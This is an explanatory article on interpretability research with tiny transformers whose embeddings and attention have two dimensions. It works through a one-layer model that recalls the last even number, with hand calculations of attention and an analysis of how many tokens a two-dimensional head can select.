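# Interpretability of tiny transformers with very low-dimensional embeddings and attention

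## What a very low-dimensional transformer is, and why anyone trains one

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer updates this vector by adding another vector to it, and a final step converts the result into a prediction. In ordinary language models, these vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. A very low-dimensional transformer has the same architecture, but its vectors have only two or three entries, so a person can plot each one as a point.

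Very low-dimensional transformers are used mainly in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, as opposed to testing the model as a black box. Researchers train them in the hope that if everything inside a model is visible, someone should be able to explain how it works.

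### The parts of a one-layer model

*Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) describes a convenient example, a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of twelve tokens and a window of eight positions. Mahajne and Moldwin trained it to recall the last even number in a string of digits, but the parts are the same whatever the task. The two widths that matter, the embedding dimension d and the head dimension d_k, are both 2. The embedding dimension is the number of coordinates in the vector that represents a token as it passes through the model. The head dimension is the number of coordinates in the queries and keys, which the attention step compares.

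The model begins by looking up two vectors, x_i for the token at position i and p_i for the position itself, and adding them:

e_i = x_i + p_i

The position vector is needed because the comparisons that follow would otherwise ignore order. The twelve two-dimensional token vectors take 24 learned numbers, and the eight position vectors take 16. Each vector that enters the attention step is therefore one of 12 × 8 = 96 points in the plane.

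Three 2 × 2 matrices, with four learned numbers each, then turn e_i into a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q e_i,  k_i = W_K e_i,  v_i = W_V e_i

The query stands for what position i is looking for, the key for what other positions match it on, and the value for what it passes on if they attend to it. Attention takes the dot product of one query with each key, divides by √d_k, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

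a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d_k)

Both j and m run only from the first position up to i. This restriction is the causal mask, and it keeps later tokens from influencing the prediction at an earlier position. The weights for a full window form an 8 × 8 table with zeros above the diagonal. Position i then receives the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j, again a point in the plane, and the residual connection adds it to what was already there:

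z_i = e_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j

Next comes the feed-forward network, which works on each position separately and has a residual connection of its own:

h_i = z_i + W_2 ReLU(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_1 is 32 × 2 and W_2 is 2 × 32, so this step lifts the point into 32 coordinates and brings it back to two. With the biases it uses 162 learned numbers. The readout, finally, gives each of the twelve tokens a score, or logit:

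logits_i = W h_i + b

W is a 12 × 2 matrix and b has 12 entries, so together they contain 36 numbers. A final softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The whole model has 250 numbers, and training sets all of them through many small adjustments that raise the probability of the correct next token.

The standard formulation, which Barez and colleagues set out for any width d, runs several attention heads in parallel and uses a further matrix to bring each head's output back to width d. It usually also includes layer normalisation, which shifts a vector's coordinates to mean zero and scales them to unit variance. In two dimensions, this turns every vector with unequal coordinates into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), collapsing the plane to two points, so Mahajne and Moldwin's model omits it.

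### One attention step by hand

Suppose three tokens, a, b and c, have the invented embeddings e_a = (3, 0), e_b = (1, 1) and e_c = (0, −1). The key matrix leaves vectors unchanged, the value matrix swaps the two coordinates, and the query matrix sends (x, y) to (x − y, −y). What is the attention output for c?

The query of c is (1, 1). Its dot products with the keys of a, b and c are 3, 2 and −1. Division by √2 gives 2.12, 1.41 and −0.71. The exponentials of these are 8.34, 4.11 and 0.49, and dividing each by their sum gives the attention weights: 0.644, 0.318 and 0.038. The values are (0, 3), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), so the weighted sum is

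0.644 × (0, 3) + 0.318 × (1, 1) + 0.038 × (−1, 0) = (0.28, 2.25)

The residual connection adds e_c, and the point that goes on to the feed-forward network is (0.28, 1.25). Most of that movement came from a. (For b, the same calculation would run over a and b alone, because of the mask.)

The key of b is at (1, 1), the same point as the query, yet a receives twice the weight because its key extends further in the query's direction. So even on a perfect plot, the nearest key may not receive the most weight. *AttentionViz* (2023), which describes a tool for plotting the queries and keys of ordinary models together, also warns that distance tracks the dot product only roughly because these vectors vary in length.

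### What goes wrong in wider models

According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the vector that runs through a transformer has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and attention heads often have 64 or 128. Reading the coordinates one at a time doesn't help explain the model, because no coordinate has a meaning of its own. One could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

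The usual remedy is projection. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. The top two directions can be plotted on a page, but the directions with the most variance may not be the most important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a simple network, not a transformer, trained to output two properties of its input, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. The network got both right on new inputs, yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. A plot of the top components shows neat clusters for the easy property and no clear sign of the hard one.

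The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), show that a two-dimensional plot can miss one of the two properties a network computes. When the researchers kept only two components, the network still identified the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

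PCA can also suggest structure that isn't there. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) cites several reports of data without oscillations whose principal components oscillate. It also recovers most of its own model's performance from the leading components, so projections can be useful but need checking case by case. Checking them on familiar data may not be enough. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), simplified versions of transformers trained on balanced parentheses and on code completion followed the originals closely on the kind of data used in training. They followed them less closely on new kinds of data, where they sometimes did worse than the originals and sometimes better.

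Even if projection lost nothing, superposition would be a further difficulty. A model in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so features share directions and interfere with one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a regular pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72° apart, so switching one feature on also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero,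 but the positive ones remain as interference. Large models may do this on an enormous scale, though Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but other causes can produce them too.

### What two dimensions change

With d = 2, Mahajne and Moldwin plot the embeddings, queries, keys, values, attention outputs and residual sums directly, without PCA or nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP. The plane can still be rotated freely, but this no longer matters much because a rotated plot is recognisably the same picture. The readout can be drawn on the plane too, since every point gives some token the highest score. The area where a given token scores highest is that token's decision region.

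Very low-dimensional transformers still have superposition. If each token counts as a feature, twelve tokens embedded in a plane are a severe case of it. The embedding can work because only one token occupies a position at a time, so the features are as sparse as possible. The interference between them is at least easy to see in two dimensions.

The exception is the hidden layer of the feed-forward network, which has 32 coordinates. Each hidden unit is zero on one side of a line in the plane and grows with distance on the other, so we can draw the layer as 32 lines and colour every point by the token that the rest of the network would predict from there. The colouring shows everything the later layers predict but doesn't fully explain how they compute it, and Mahajne and Moldwin limit their claim of "near-complete interpretability" to the attention and embedding pathway.

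People also train such models for other reasons. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, wanted to watch embeddings move during training and chose two dimensions "for simplicity and ease of visualization". The network replaces attention with a plain sum, so it has no queries or keys. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses a single dimension in models of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of a system that settles into a repeating cycle, and plots the oscillator's state directly against the query, key and value.

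### Small in which way?

"Tiny transformer" can mean several things, and most tiny transformers are not low-dimensional. In *Understanding Transformers Using A Minimal Example*, Timm (2025) trained a model with only two layers, about 10,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 19 tokens on sentences about fruit and taste. Its embeddings still have 20 coordinates, so Timm has to draw each vector as a stack of five coloured boxes, using four numbers for each box's height, width, depth and colour. Readers can see when two stacks look alike, but they can't read distances, angles or dot products from the drawing.

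A transformer can have few layers and still be high-dimensional. The 2021 framework by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues deals with models of at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, but those two-layer and smaller models have wide layers. A much-studied model of addition modulo 113 has one layer. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) specifies vectors of 128 coordinates, four heads of width 32 and 512 hidden units for it. That comes to a little under 200,000 weights. The model remains a standard test case and also appears in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026).

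A low-dimensional transformer can still have many parameters. Each extra hidden unit in the two-dimensional model adds five parameters, so a model with 200,000 of them would have about a million, even though every embedding, query and key would still be a point in the plane. Such a model might still be hard to interpret, because each hidden unit defines a line in the plane and a person would have to follow 200,000 of them.

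### Three questions behind one trade-off

When people say that a narrower model can do less but is easier to inspect, "can do less" and "easier to inspect" each cover several things that need to be considered separately. A similar trade-off appears in weight-sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero. Barez and colleagues report that sparser models had smaller, more readable circuits but performed worse, although using larger models reduced the trade-off.

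A task is representable at a given width if some set of weights can do it, and learnable if training finds such weights. The result is readable if a person can correctly explain how the weights do the task. If a two-dimensional model gets only 60% of its answers right, there may be no weights that do better, or training may have failed to find them. Building a working set of weights by hand would prove that a solution exists, but no number of failed training runs can prove that none does. Muşat's experiments show how much can depend on the training run. At one setting, 100 random starts produced 12 models whose embeddings formed a circle and 88 whose embeddings did not, with average accuracies of 65.9% and 51.6% on sums kept out of training. All 100 models were two-dimensional, so the limits of two dimensions can't explain the difference.

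Someone can see every state of a system without understanding it. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as the extreme case. It lets a computer calculate on encrypted data, so an observer could record every intermediate value and learn nothing about what the calculation was for. With a two-dimensional transformer, a plot can support an explanation of the weights that is wrong, or that holds for one trained model but not the next. Mahajne and Moldwin list among their limitations that they analysed a single model from one random seed.

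Width can also affect the answers to the three questions separately. A third dimension might let training find a solution that two dimensions could already represent, but a reader would then have to rotate a 3D plot to see it.

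## A complete example: recalling the last even number

Mahajne and Moldwin's model learns one rule about strings made of the symbol + and the integers 0 to 10, each of which is a single token. Whenever + appears, the next token must be the most recent even number. After 5 3 8 7 +, the right answer is 8. If the string continues 8 10 2 4 +, the next answer is 4. Anything may follow a number, so the rule only applies to predictions made at a +. If no even number has appeared yet, any answer counts as correct.

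The task needs attention but little else. At a +, the model has to find the even numbers among the earlier tokens, select the latest one and reproduce it. It can't get the answer from the current token alone or from the token a fixed number of places back.

Even much larger models can make errors on this kind of lookup. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar task, in which a string contains instructions to write, read or ignore a bit, and each read instruction calls for the bit most recently written. The main transformer in the study had six layers and 19 million parameters and processed strings of 512 symbols. It seemed to learn the task perfectly on strings like those in training, but made sporadic errors when ignore instructions were much more or much less common. A one-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads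 one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

The even-number model is the 250-parameter transformer described in the previous section. Its embeddings and attention matrices account for only 52 of those parameters, assuming the query, key and value matrices have no biases.

### Why the loss can fall before the errors do

The training data consist of 2,000 strings of 20 to 50 tokens, which a program writes one token at a time. After a +, it always writes the last even number. Otherwise, it writes + with probability 0.3 and a random one of the eleven numbers with probability 0.7. Training runs for 20,000 steps, with eight windows per step, and takes 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop without a graphics processor.

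Mahajne and Moldwin track two measures. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions. The rule error is the share of + positions at which the model's top prediction is not the last even number. The loss drops steeply in roughly the first 2,000 steps and then declines more slowly. The rule error falls from about 90% to near 0% during training.

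The loss can start to fall well before the rule error does, because it counts every prediction and a model can improve many of them without attending to earlier tokens. The researchers observe that their model learns the token frequencies first. They don't calculate how much this lowers the loss, but we can do so from the recipe for the strings. Since + never follows +, it makes up about 23% of all tokens, not 30% as the paper states. A model that gives all twelve tokens equal probability has a loss of ln 12, or about 2.48. If it then learns the right probabilities after a number, and learns that some even number always follows +, but not which one, its loss falls to about 2.17. Perfect recall would bring the loss down to 1.76, and it can't go lower because the remaining tokens are random.

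So more than two-fifths of the possible improvement requires no recall. But a model that had made only this improvement would still choose the wrong even number five times out of six. Its rule error would be 83%, compared with 92% for random guessing among twelve tokens. The rule error also depends only on the top prediction, so it doesn't change if the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 25% while another token stays ahead.

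The embeddings keep changing long after the steep drop in the loss. The + token moves away from the numbers within the first few thousand steps, the even and odd numbers separate between steps 5,000 and 10,000, and the positions gradually become ordered.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied a one-layer transformer that had to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. The first answer was a copy of the first number, and the model learned that early. Its loss then stalled, although the share of attention going to the right positions was already rising. When they fixed the embeddings and attention weights at their final values and retrained the remaining layers from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Fixing the feed-forward network instead made little difference. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that the plateau also disappears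 in models that learn facts about individuals if they have the learned attention patterns from the start.

The even-number model may also have had to learn which positions to attend to before its errors could fall, though Mahajne and Moldwin report no equivalent test. The timing of each stage could also vary from run to run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on a task in which each output bit depended on three of sixteen earlier bits. The models learned the output bits in sudden jumps, and the order and timing varied with the random seed. In the Pythia family of language models, some of the smaller models never learned a simple repetition task that models of the same size trained with other seeds did learn.

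The window limits accuracy in a way that training can't fix. A + in the last of the eight places has seven tokens before it, and if the last even number came before those, the model has no access to it. With strings from this recipe, that happens only about once in 3,000 cases, because all seven tokens would have to be odd numbers (any earlier + would have put an even number in the window). A + in the first place has no earlier tokens in the window, so a rule error near 0% can only describe cases in which the window contains the answer.

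### From the string to the prediction

Mahajne and Moldwin summarise the trained model's computation as an algorithm:

1. Place each token at a point that depends on both its identity and its position.
2. Give + a query unlike that of any number.
3. Compare this query with the keys, so that the latest even number gets the highest score.
4. Fetch that number's value.
5. Add the value to the point for +, which moves it into the decision region of the right answer.

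They trace these steps for the string 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, numbering its positions from 0 to 7. The correct output after the final + is 6. To produce it, the model has to skip the odd numbers 9 and 5 and select the 6 rather than the 4 just before it.

**Embeddings.** The six even numbers are spread out at the top of the plane, the five odd numbers are close together in the centre, and + lies far from both groups. The spacing matters for the even numbers because the model may have to output any one of them, whereas it never has to distinguish between odd numbers. The position vectors are stacked vertically, with position 0 at the bottom and position 7 at the top. Adding a position vector to a token moves the token up or down, so each token has eight possible points, one per position. These shifts are small compared with the distances between the groups, so the groups stay apart. The example string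 uses eight of the 96 resulting points.

**Queries and keys.** The queries for + form a narrow line, well away from the queries for numbers. The keys for even numbers are closer to this line than the keys for odd numbers, and within each token's set of keys, later positions are closer to the line. Attention uses dot products rather than distances, so the researchers also plot the dot product of every possible + query with every possible key. Even numbers consistently score higher than odd ones, and later positions score higher than earlier ones.

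In the example, the final + scores highest with the 6 at position 4, and the + at position 2 scores highest with the 4 at position 0. The second 4 and the 6 would have scored higher with this earlier +, but they come after it in the string, so the causal mask hides them. After the softmax, most of the weight at each + goes to the right number.

**Values.** Attention at each + is so concentrated that its output is nearly a copy of one value vector. For the final +, that is the value vector of the 6.

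**Decision regions.** The feed-forward network and readout together assign twelve probabilities to every point in the plane. In the upper half, no number stands out and the top prediction is +. This makes sense because + follows a number 30% of the time, while each of the eleven numbers does so only about 6% of the time. The lower half contains six regions, one for each even number, where that number gets nearly all the probability.

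All eight copies of + lie in the lower half before attention is applied. The embedding of + therefore determines that the prediction will be an even number, and attention determines which one. Adding the value of the 6 moves the final + into the region for 6, and the model predicts 6. The + at position 2 moves into the region for 4 in the same way. The numbers in the string end up in the upper half, where the model predicts + without much confidence.

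The researchers draw the value vectors on top of the decision regions and point out that the even numbers appear in the same order in both. This plot shows which way each value pushes the embedding but not where the sum lands, and the later layers receive the sum of the embedding and the attention output. The researchers compare this plot to the logit lens, a method that passes intermediate vectors from a larger model through its final layer. Their plot of the sums is better evidence, and in it both + tokens land in the correct regions.

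### Why two dimensions are enough

The paper shows that two dimensions are enough by training a model that works, but it doesn't derive why they are enough. The argument below follows from the equations but is not in the paper.

Take a + at position i, with query q. The key for token t at position j is W_K(x_t + p_j), so its score (before the division by √2) is

q · k_j = q · W_K x_t + q · W_K p_j = A(t) + B(j)

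A(t) and B(j) both depend on the query, but the query stays the same while the model compares keys. Across those keys, A(t) varies only with the token and B(j) only with its position. No term depends on the combination of token and position, so the model can't boost recent even numbers without boosting recent odd numbers equally.

This leads to two requirements. An even number at the very start of the window has to score higher than an odd number right before the +. The difference between the lowest A of any even number and the highest A of any other token must therefore be greater than the whole range of B:

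min A(even) − max A(other) > B(latest) − B(earliest)

The later of two even numbers also has to win, whichever numbers they are. The hardest case is two neighbours in which the earlier one has the highest A of all the even numbers and the later one has the lowest. The spread of A among the even numbers must therefore be smaller than the smallest step in B from one position to the next:

max A(even) − min A(even) < min [B(j + 1) − B(j)]

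The even numbers must therefore be almost level in the direction that the query measures. That direction is a poor place to store their identity, since moving a number by one position changes its coordinate more than replacing it with another even number does. At right angles to it, the model can spread the even numbers as widely as it likes without affecting any score, and the value matrix can read that coordinate and discard the other. So the model uses one dimension to choose a token and the other to record which token it is. (A single dimension isn't strictly impossible. Each combination of even number and position could still have its own place on a line, but the later layers would have to tell apart dozens of closely interleaved points.)

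Liu and colleagues use a score of the same form to prove that a two-layer transformer can solve their read-and-write task. In the second layer, each position j in a string of length T gets a score of j/T, plus a bonus of 1 if the first layer has marked it as holding a written bit. The bonus exceeds any difference in j/T, so the latest marked position scores highest. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) also adds a term for position, so that when several keys tie for the top score, the softmax favours the rightmost. Such terms also appear in ordinary trained models. In the GPT-2 attention heads that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) plots, part of the score depends only on the key's position and rises steadily with it, which favours nearby tokens.

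### A check with invented numbers

Suppose position j has the vector (0, j), so each step forward raises a token by 1. The odd numbers are all at (0, 2), and + is at (0, −20). The even numbers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have horizontal coordinates −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Their heights range from 10 for the number 6 to 10.5 for the number 4, which makes the example string as hard as possible.

The key matrix leaves vectors unchanged. The value matrix keeps the horizontal coordinate and sets the vertical one to zero. The query matrix sends (x, y) to (0, −y). The final + is at (0, −13), so its query is (0, 13), and its score with each key is 13 times the key's vertical coordinate.

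These numbers satisfy both requirements. Even numbers have heights at least 8 above those of odd numbers, and the seven positions before the final + differ by at most 6, so position can't lift an odd number above an even one. The heights of the even numbers differ by at most 0.5, and each position adds 1, so a later even number is always higher than an earlier one. The table gives the heights for the example string and the resulting attention weights, first for a shorter query, (0, 1), and then for the actual one.

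| Position | Token | Token height | Position height | Total | Weight with query (0, 1) | Weight with query (0, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | + | −20 | 2 | −18 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 4 | 10.5 | 3 | 13.5 | 0.388 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 0.553 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
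| 7 | + | −20 | 7 | −13 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The 6 has the highest score with either query, but the longer query gives it more of the attention. With (0, 13), the horizontal coordinate of the attention output is 0.990 × 1 + 0.010 × (−1) = 0.98, close to the 6's coordinate of 1. With (0, 1), it is only 0.12, barely on the 6's side of the midpoint between 4 and 6.

If the start of the string is changed to make it 4 4 4 4 6 9 5 +, the short query fails. The 6 still has the highest single score, but the four 4s together receive more weight, and the output moves to −0.13, on the 4's side. The long query still gives 0.98. So the two requirements ensure that the right key has the highest score, but the gap between that score and the rest must also be wide enough. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, gives the same remedy for such constructions, which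 is to multiply the queries by a large factor to concentrate the weight on the top key.

The residual connection then adds the embedding of +, which moves the point to (0.98, −13). The readout can predict the next token from this point without the feed-forward network, whose weights can all be zero. For a point (x, y), the readout gives each even number a score of 2ax − a², where a is that number's horizontal coordinate. It gives + a score of y and each odd number a score of y − 1. At (0.98, −13), the scores are 0.96 for 6, −2.96 for 4, −3.12 for 8 and −13 for +, so the model predicts 6 with a probability of about 96%.

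These weights give the right answer at every + that has an even number earlier in its window. At most about 1% of the attention goes to the wrong tokens, and since the even numbers are at most 10 apart horizontally, this moves the output by at most about 0.1. The output would have to move by 1 to be read as a different number. Two dimensions are therefore enough to represent the rule, whether or not training finds it.

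The construction works because the window has only eight positions. With more positions, the range of B would grow until a late odd number outscored an early even one. The query also shrinks by 1 with each position and would reach zero at position 20. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if position vectors grow linearly, attention will eventually go to the wrong place as strings get longer, unless the position part of the query contributes nothing when multiplied by the position part of the key. A one-layer model that they trained on strings of length 500 attended to the right token early in a string of 834, but by the end its attention had shifted entirely to recent tokens that carried no information about the answer.

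### How complete is the explanation?

The trained arrangement resembles the invented one. The even numbers are at the top, the odd numbers are bunched together, + is far away, and the positions rise in order over a short distance. Mahajne and Moldwin also show that the scores rise with position and are higher for even numbers. But they don't report two things that anyone with the trained weights could calculate: whether the gap between even and odd numbers exceeds the whole range of the position terms, and whether the even numbers' scores differ from each other by less than one position step.

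Doing so might also explain the mistakes. The rule error is near 0% but not zero, and an algorithm that always retrieves the last even number can't account for the remaining errors. If the argument above applies to the trained model, errors should be most common where an even number with a low token term comes straight after one with a high token term, especially if the high-term number appears several times. This would be a useful test of whether the explanation predicts the model's failures as well as its successes.

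The researchers limit their claim of near-complete interpretability to the attention and embedding pathway, which has only 52 of the 250 parameters. The feed-forward network has almost two-thirds of the parameters, and the researchers examine it only through the decision regions that it and the readout produce together. They don't explain what any of the 32 hidden units does.

The picture of the regions also doesn't show how much the feed-forward network contributes. The lower half of the plane divides into six regions even in the invented model, where that network does nothing. In the trained model, it might create those regions, sharpen them, or mainly flatten the probabilities in the upper half, where the model needs to give all eleven numbers equal probability whatever number it has just seen. Redrawing the map without the feed-forward network would be a simple first test, although the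 readout was trained with that network and might do badly without it for that reason alone.

The paper also reports no causal interventions, meaning experiments that change one part of the computation and observe the effect. The trace shows exactly what the model computed for one string, which is more than a projected plot from a larger model can offer, but the algorithm is a claim about all strings. Interventions could test that claim further. If the position ladder selects the latest even number, giving every key the same position term should leave the model able to ignore odd numbers but unable to tell a recent even number from an old one. If the value vector carries the number's identity, replacing the 6's value vector with the 8's should change the prediction to 8. It would also be feasible to check every possible window of eight tokens, since there are only about 430 million.

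Baherwani and colleagues ran this kind of intervention on the much larger Pythia models. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved version of a model that could do a task and inserted them into the previous version, which couldn't. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the attention patterns helped cause the improvement.

Attention weights alone can be misleading. Liu and colleagues show a model that predicts correctly while giving an incorrect token more attention than the correct one. A token's influence also depends on the length of its value vector, and when they accounted for this, the correct token had the most influence. Mahajne and Moldwin avoid this mistake for their example string by plotting the attention outputs as well as the weights.

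The most serious gap is probably the reliance on a single trained model. The researchers suggest comparing seeds to see which parts of the geometry the task requires and which vary freely. The argument about scores gives some idea of what to expect. If a model solves the task by giving the last even number the top score, the even numbers must be nearly level in the direction of the query. Their order across the plane shouldn't matter, since the invented model would work equally well with any other order. Some seeds might also find a solution that doesn't put the last even number on top at all. At 10 to 15 minutes per run, training a hundred models would take about a day on one laptop, and the code is public. (An AI coding tool, Cursor Agent, wrote nearly all of it. The researchers state that they independently verified the training results, the figures and their interpretation.)

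Mahajne and Moldwin describe the capacity of the plane as the main limitation of their approach. The plane can hold twelve tokens for this rule, but they don't expect it to work for more complex conditional rules, and certainly not for language modelling. They add that the model is unusually easy to describe because it has a single layer and a single head. With several of each, later layers would move points that earlier layers had already moved, making it harder to describe the computation as one push into the right region.

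## What a two-dimensional query-key space can select

The even-number model looks for the same thing at every +, so all its + queries can point in much the same direction. Other tasks need a head that attends to different tokens in different contexts. How many tokens can a head select among when its queries and keys have only two coordinates?

A head's scores for n queries and n keys form an n × n table. If each query and key has one coordinate, each entry is the query's coordinate times the key's. Each further coordinate adds another table of this kind. The rank of a table is the smallest number of such tables that add up to it, so if queries and keys have d_k coordinates, the score table has rank at most d_k, however wide the embeddings are. With d_k = 2, 400 numbers determine all 10,000 scores for 100 queries and 100 keys.

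### One coordinate

With one coordinate, a score is the query times the key. Suppose the keys are −1, 0 and 2. A query of 3 gives them scores of −3, 0 and 6, so the largest key scores highest. A query of −3 gives 3, 0 and −6, so the smallest key scores highest. A query of 0 gives all three the same score. The query's sign determines whether the largest or smallest key scores highest, and its magnitude determines the margin. No query can make the middle key score higher than both of the others.

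A key between two others can still receive some attention, but if it lies exactly halfway, it gets at most a third. Its score is then the average of the other two scores. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so the middle key's attention weight can't exceed the average of the other two weights.

### Two coordinates

In two dimensions, a key's score is the query's length times the distance the key extends in the query's direction. If a line perpendicular to the query moves towards the keys from far out in the query's direction, the first key it meets has the highest score.

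The convex hull of the keys is the area that a rubber band stretched around all of them would enclose. The highest-scoring key is always at a corner of the hull, and two corners tie when the query points outward at a right angle to the edge between them. A key inside the hull can't outscore every corner because it is a weighted average of the corners, and its score is the same weighted average of their scores.

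Each key at a corner, however, gets the highest score for some range of query directions. That range equals the angle through which the band turns at the corner. These angles add up to 360°, so ten corners average 36° each and a hundred average 3.6°.

If the keys lie on a circle, every one of them is a corner. So a two-dimensional head can in principle select any single token out of any number. But the model has to be able to put its keys there. In the even-number model, each key is the sum of a token part and a position part. The hull of all such sums has at most as many corners as the hulls of the two parts put together, so at most 12 + 8 = 20 of the 96 possible keys can be corners. (Only eight keys compete at a time, one for each position, so a key inside the large hull can still win in some windows.)

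### Selecting several tokens at once

Suppose four keys sit at the north, east, south and west of a circle. A query pointing north-east gives equal weight to the north and east keys and less to the others. No query can score both north and south above both east and west, because the two pairs have the same midpoint and therefore the same total score.

No arrangement of four keys in two dimensions lets a head select every possible subset of them. If one key lies in the triangle formed by the other three, no query can score it above all three. Otherwise the four keys form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, and no query can score both ends of one diagonal above both ends of the other.

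Four coordinates are enough to select any pair. Number the keys t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and put key t at (t, t², t³, t⁴). To select keys a and b, we want a score that is highest at those two and lower everywhere else, such as

−(t − a)²(t − b)²

This expands to a constant plus multiples of t, t², t³ and t⁴. The query contains the coefficients of those four powers, and the constant doesn't affect the softmax because it is the same for every key. The same method selects any q keys with 2q coordinates. Three coordinates aren't enough for pairs once there are five keys. This follows from Radon's theorem, which is about when the convex hulls of two sets of points must overlap.

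*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) formalizes this kind of selection as a task called sparse averaging. Each of N positions contains a vector of length at most 1, its own index and a list of q positions. The correct output at each position is the average of the vectors at the q positions on its list. A model approximates the task to accuracy ε if, for every input, no output is further than ε from the correct average. The paper uses the task to show that what an attention unit can compute depends on its embedding dimension. By the construction above, a head with 2q coordinates can give the listed positions equal weight and the rest almost none, provided that its queries are long enough and an earlier step converts each list into the right query.

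These results don't show that training would find the weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) studies training on a simpler version of the task, with one list per input instead of one per position. It proves that gradient-based training can succeed when the vectors are drawn randomly from a normal distribution and every list of q positions is equally likely.

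### The cost of precision

A circle has room for any number of keys, but they get closer together as their number grows. Suppose n keys of length |k| are evenly spaced and a query of length |q| points straight at one of them. That key scores |q||k|. Its neighbours are 2π/n radians away and score |q||k| cos(2π/n). The difference is

|q||k| (1 − cos(2π/n)) ≈ 2π² |q||k| / n²

With ten times as many keys, the gap is only about a hundredth as large.

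For the right key to get 100 times the weight of each neighbour, the gap divided by √2 must equal ln 100, so the gap must be about 6.51. The table shows what this requires.

| Number of keys | Angle between neighbours | Required product of lengths | Length of each, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 36° | 34 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 3,300 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 0.36° | 330,000 | 574 |

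When the correct key gets 100 times the weight of each neighbour, it receives about 98% of the attention, because keys further round the circle get almost nothing. If the product of the query and key lengths stayed at 34 while the number of keys rose from 10 to 100, the correct key would get 5% more weight than each neighbour and about 12% of the total.

In any other arrangement of n keys within a circle of radius R, the smallest lead also shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². If the keys are the corners of a convex polygon, its perimeter is at most 2πR and the turns at its corners add up to 360°. At least one corner therefore has both a turn and an adjoining edge no more than twice the average. That corner's lead over the key at the other end of the edge is at most the query's length times the edge's length times the sine of the turn. The edge and the turn each shrink at least as fast as 1/n,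 which gives the 1/n² bound.

This is likely to make training harder. Embeddings and weight matrices usually start small, so with 100 keys the queries and keys would have to grow a lot before attention concentrated on one token. Until then, the head would output a blend of neighbouring values. The query's direction also has to be precise. If it is 0.9° off, the lead over the nearer neighbour falls from 100 to 1 to only 10 to 1, and at 1.8° the two keys tie. A single training update that turned the query by two degrees could therefore change which token the head selects. I expect training to become difficult long before the plane can't fit more keys, but I can't confirm this from these calculations, which only cover what weights can represent.

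Rounding can also erase the gap between the right key's score and its neighbours' scores. With 100 keys, and the right key set to get 100 times as much attention as each neighbour, the right key scores 2,333.8 after division by √2 and its two neighbours score 2,329.2. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in the training of large models, can store only multiples of 16 in this range. All three scores round to 2,336, so each of the three keys gets a third of the attention. Storing the scores in a 32-bit format would keep them distinct, provided the software hadn't already rounded the coordinates.

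### Theorems that seem to conflict

Two dimensions are enough to select any one of n tokens if their keys lie on a circle. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that a head may need as many dimensions as there are tokens to produce a given set of attention weights exactly. The two results are compatible because selecting a token does not require exact weights.

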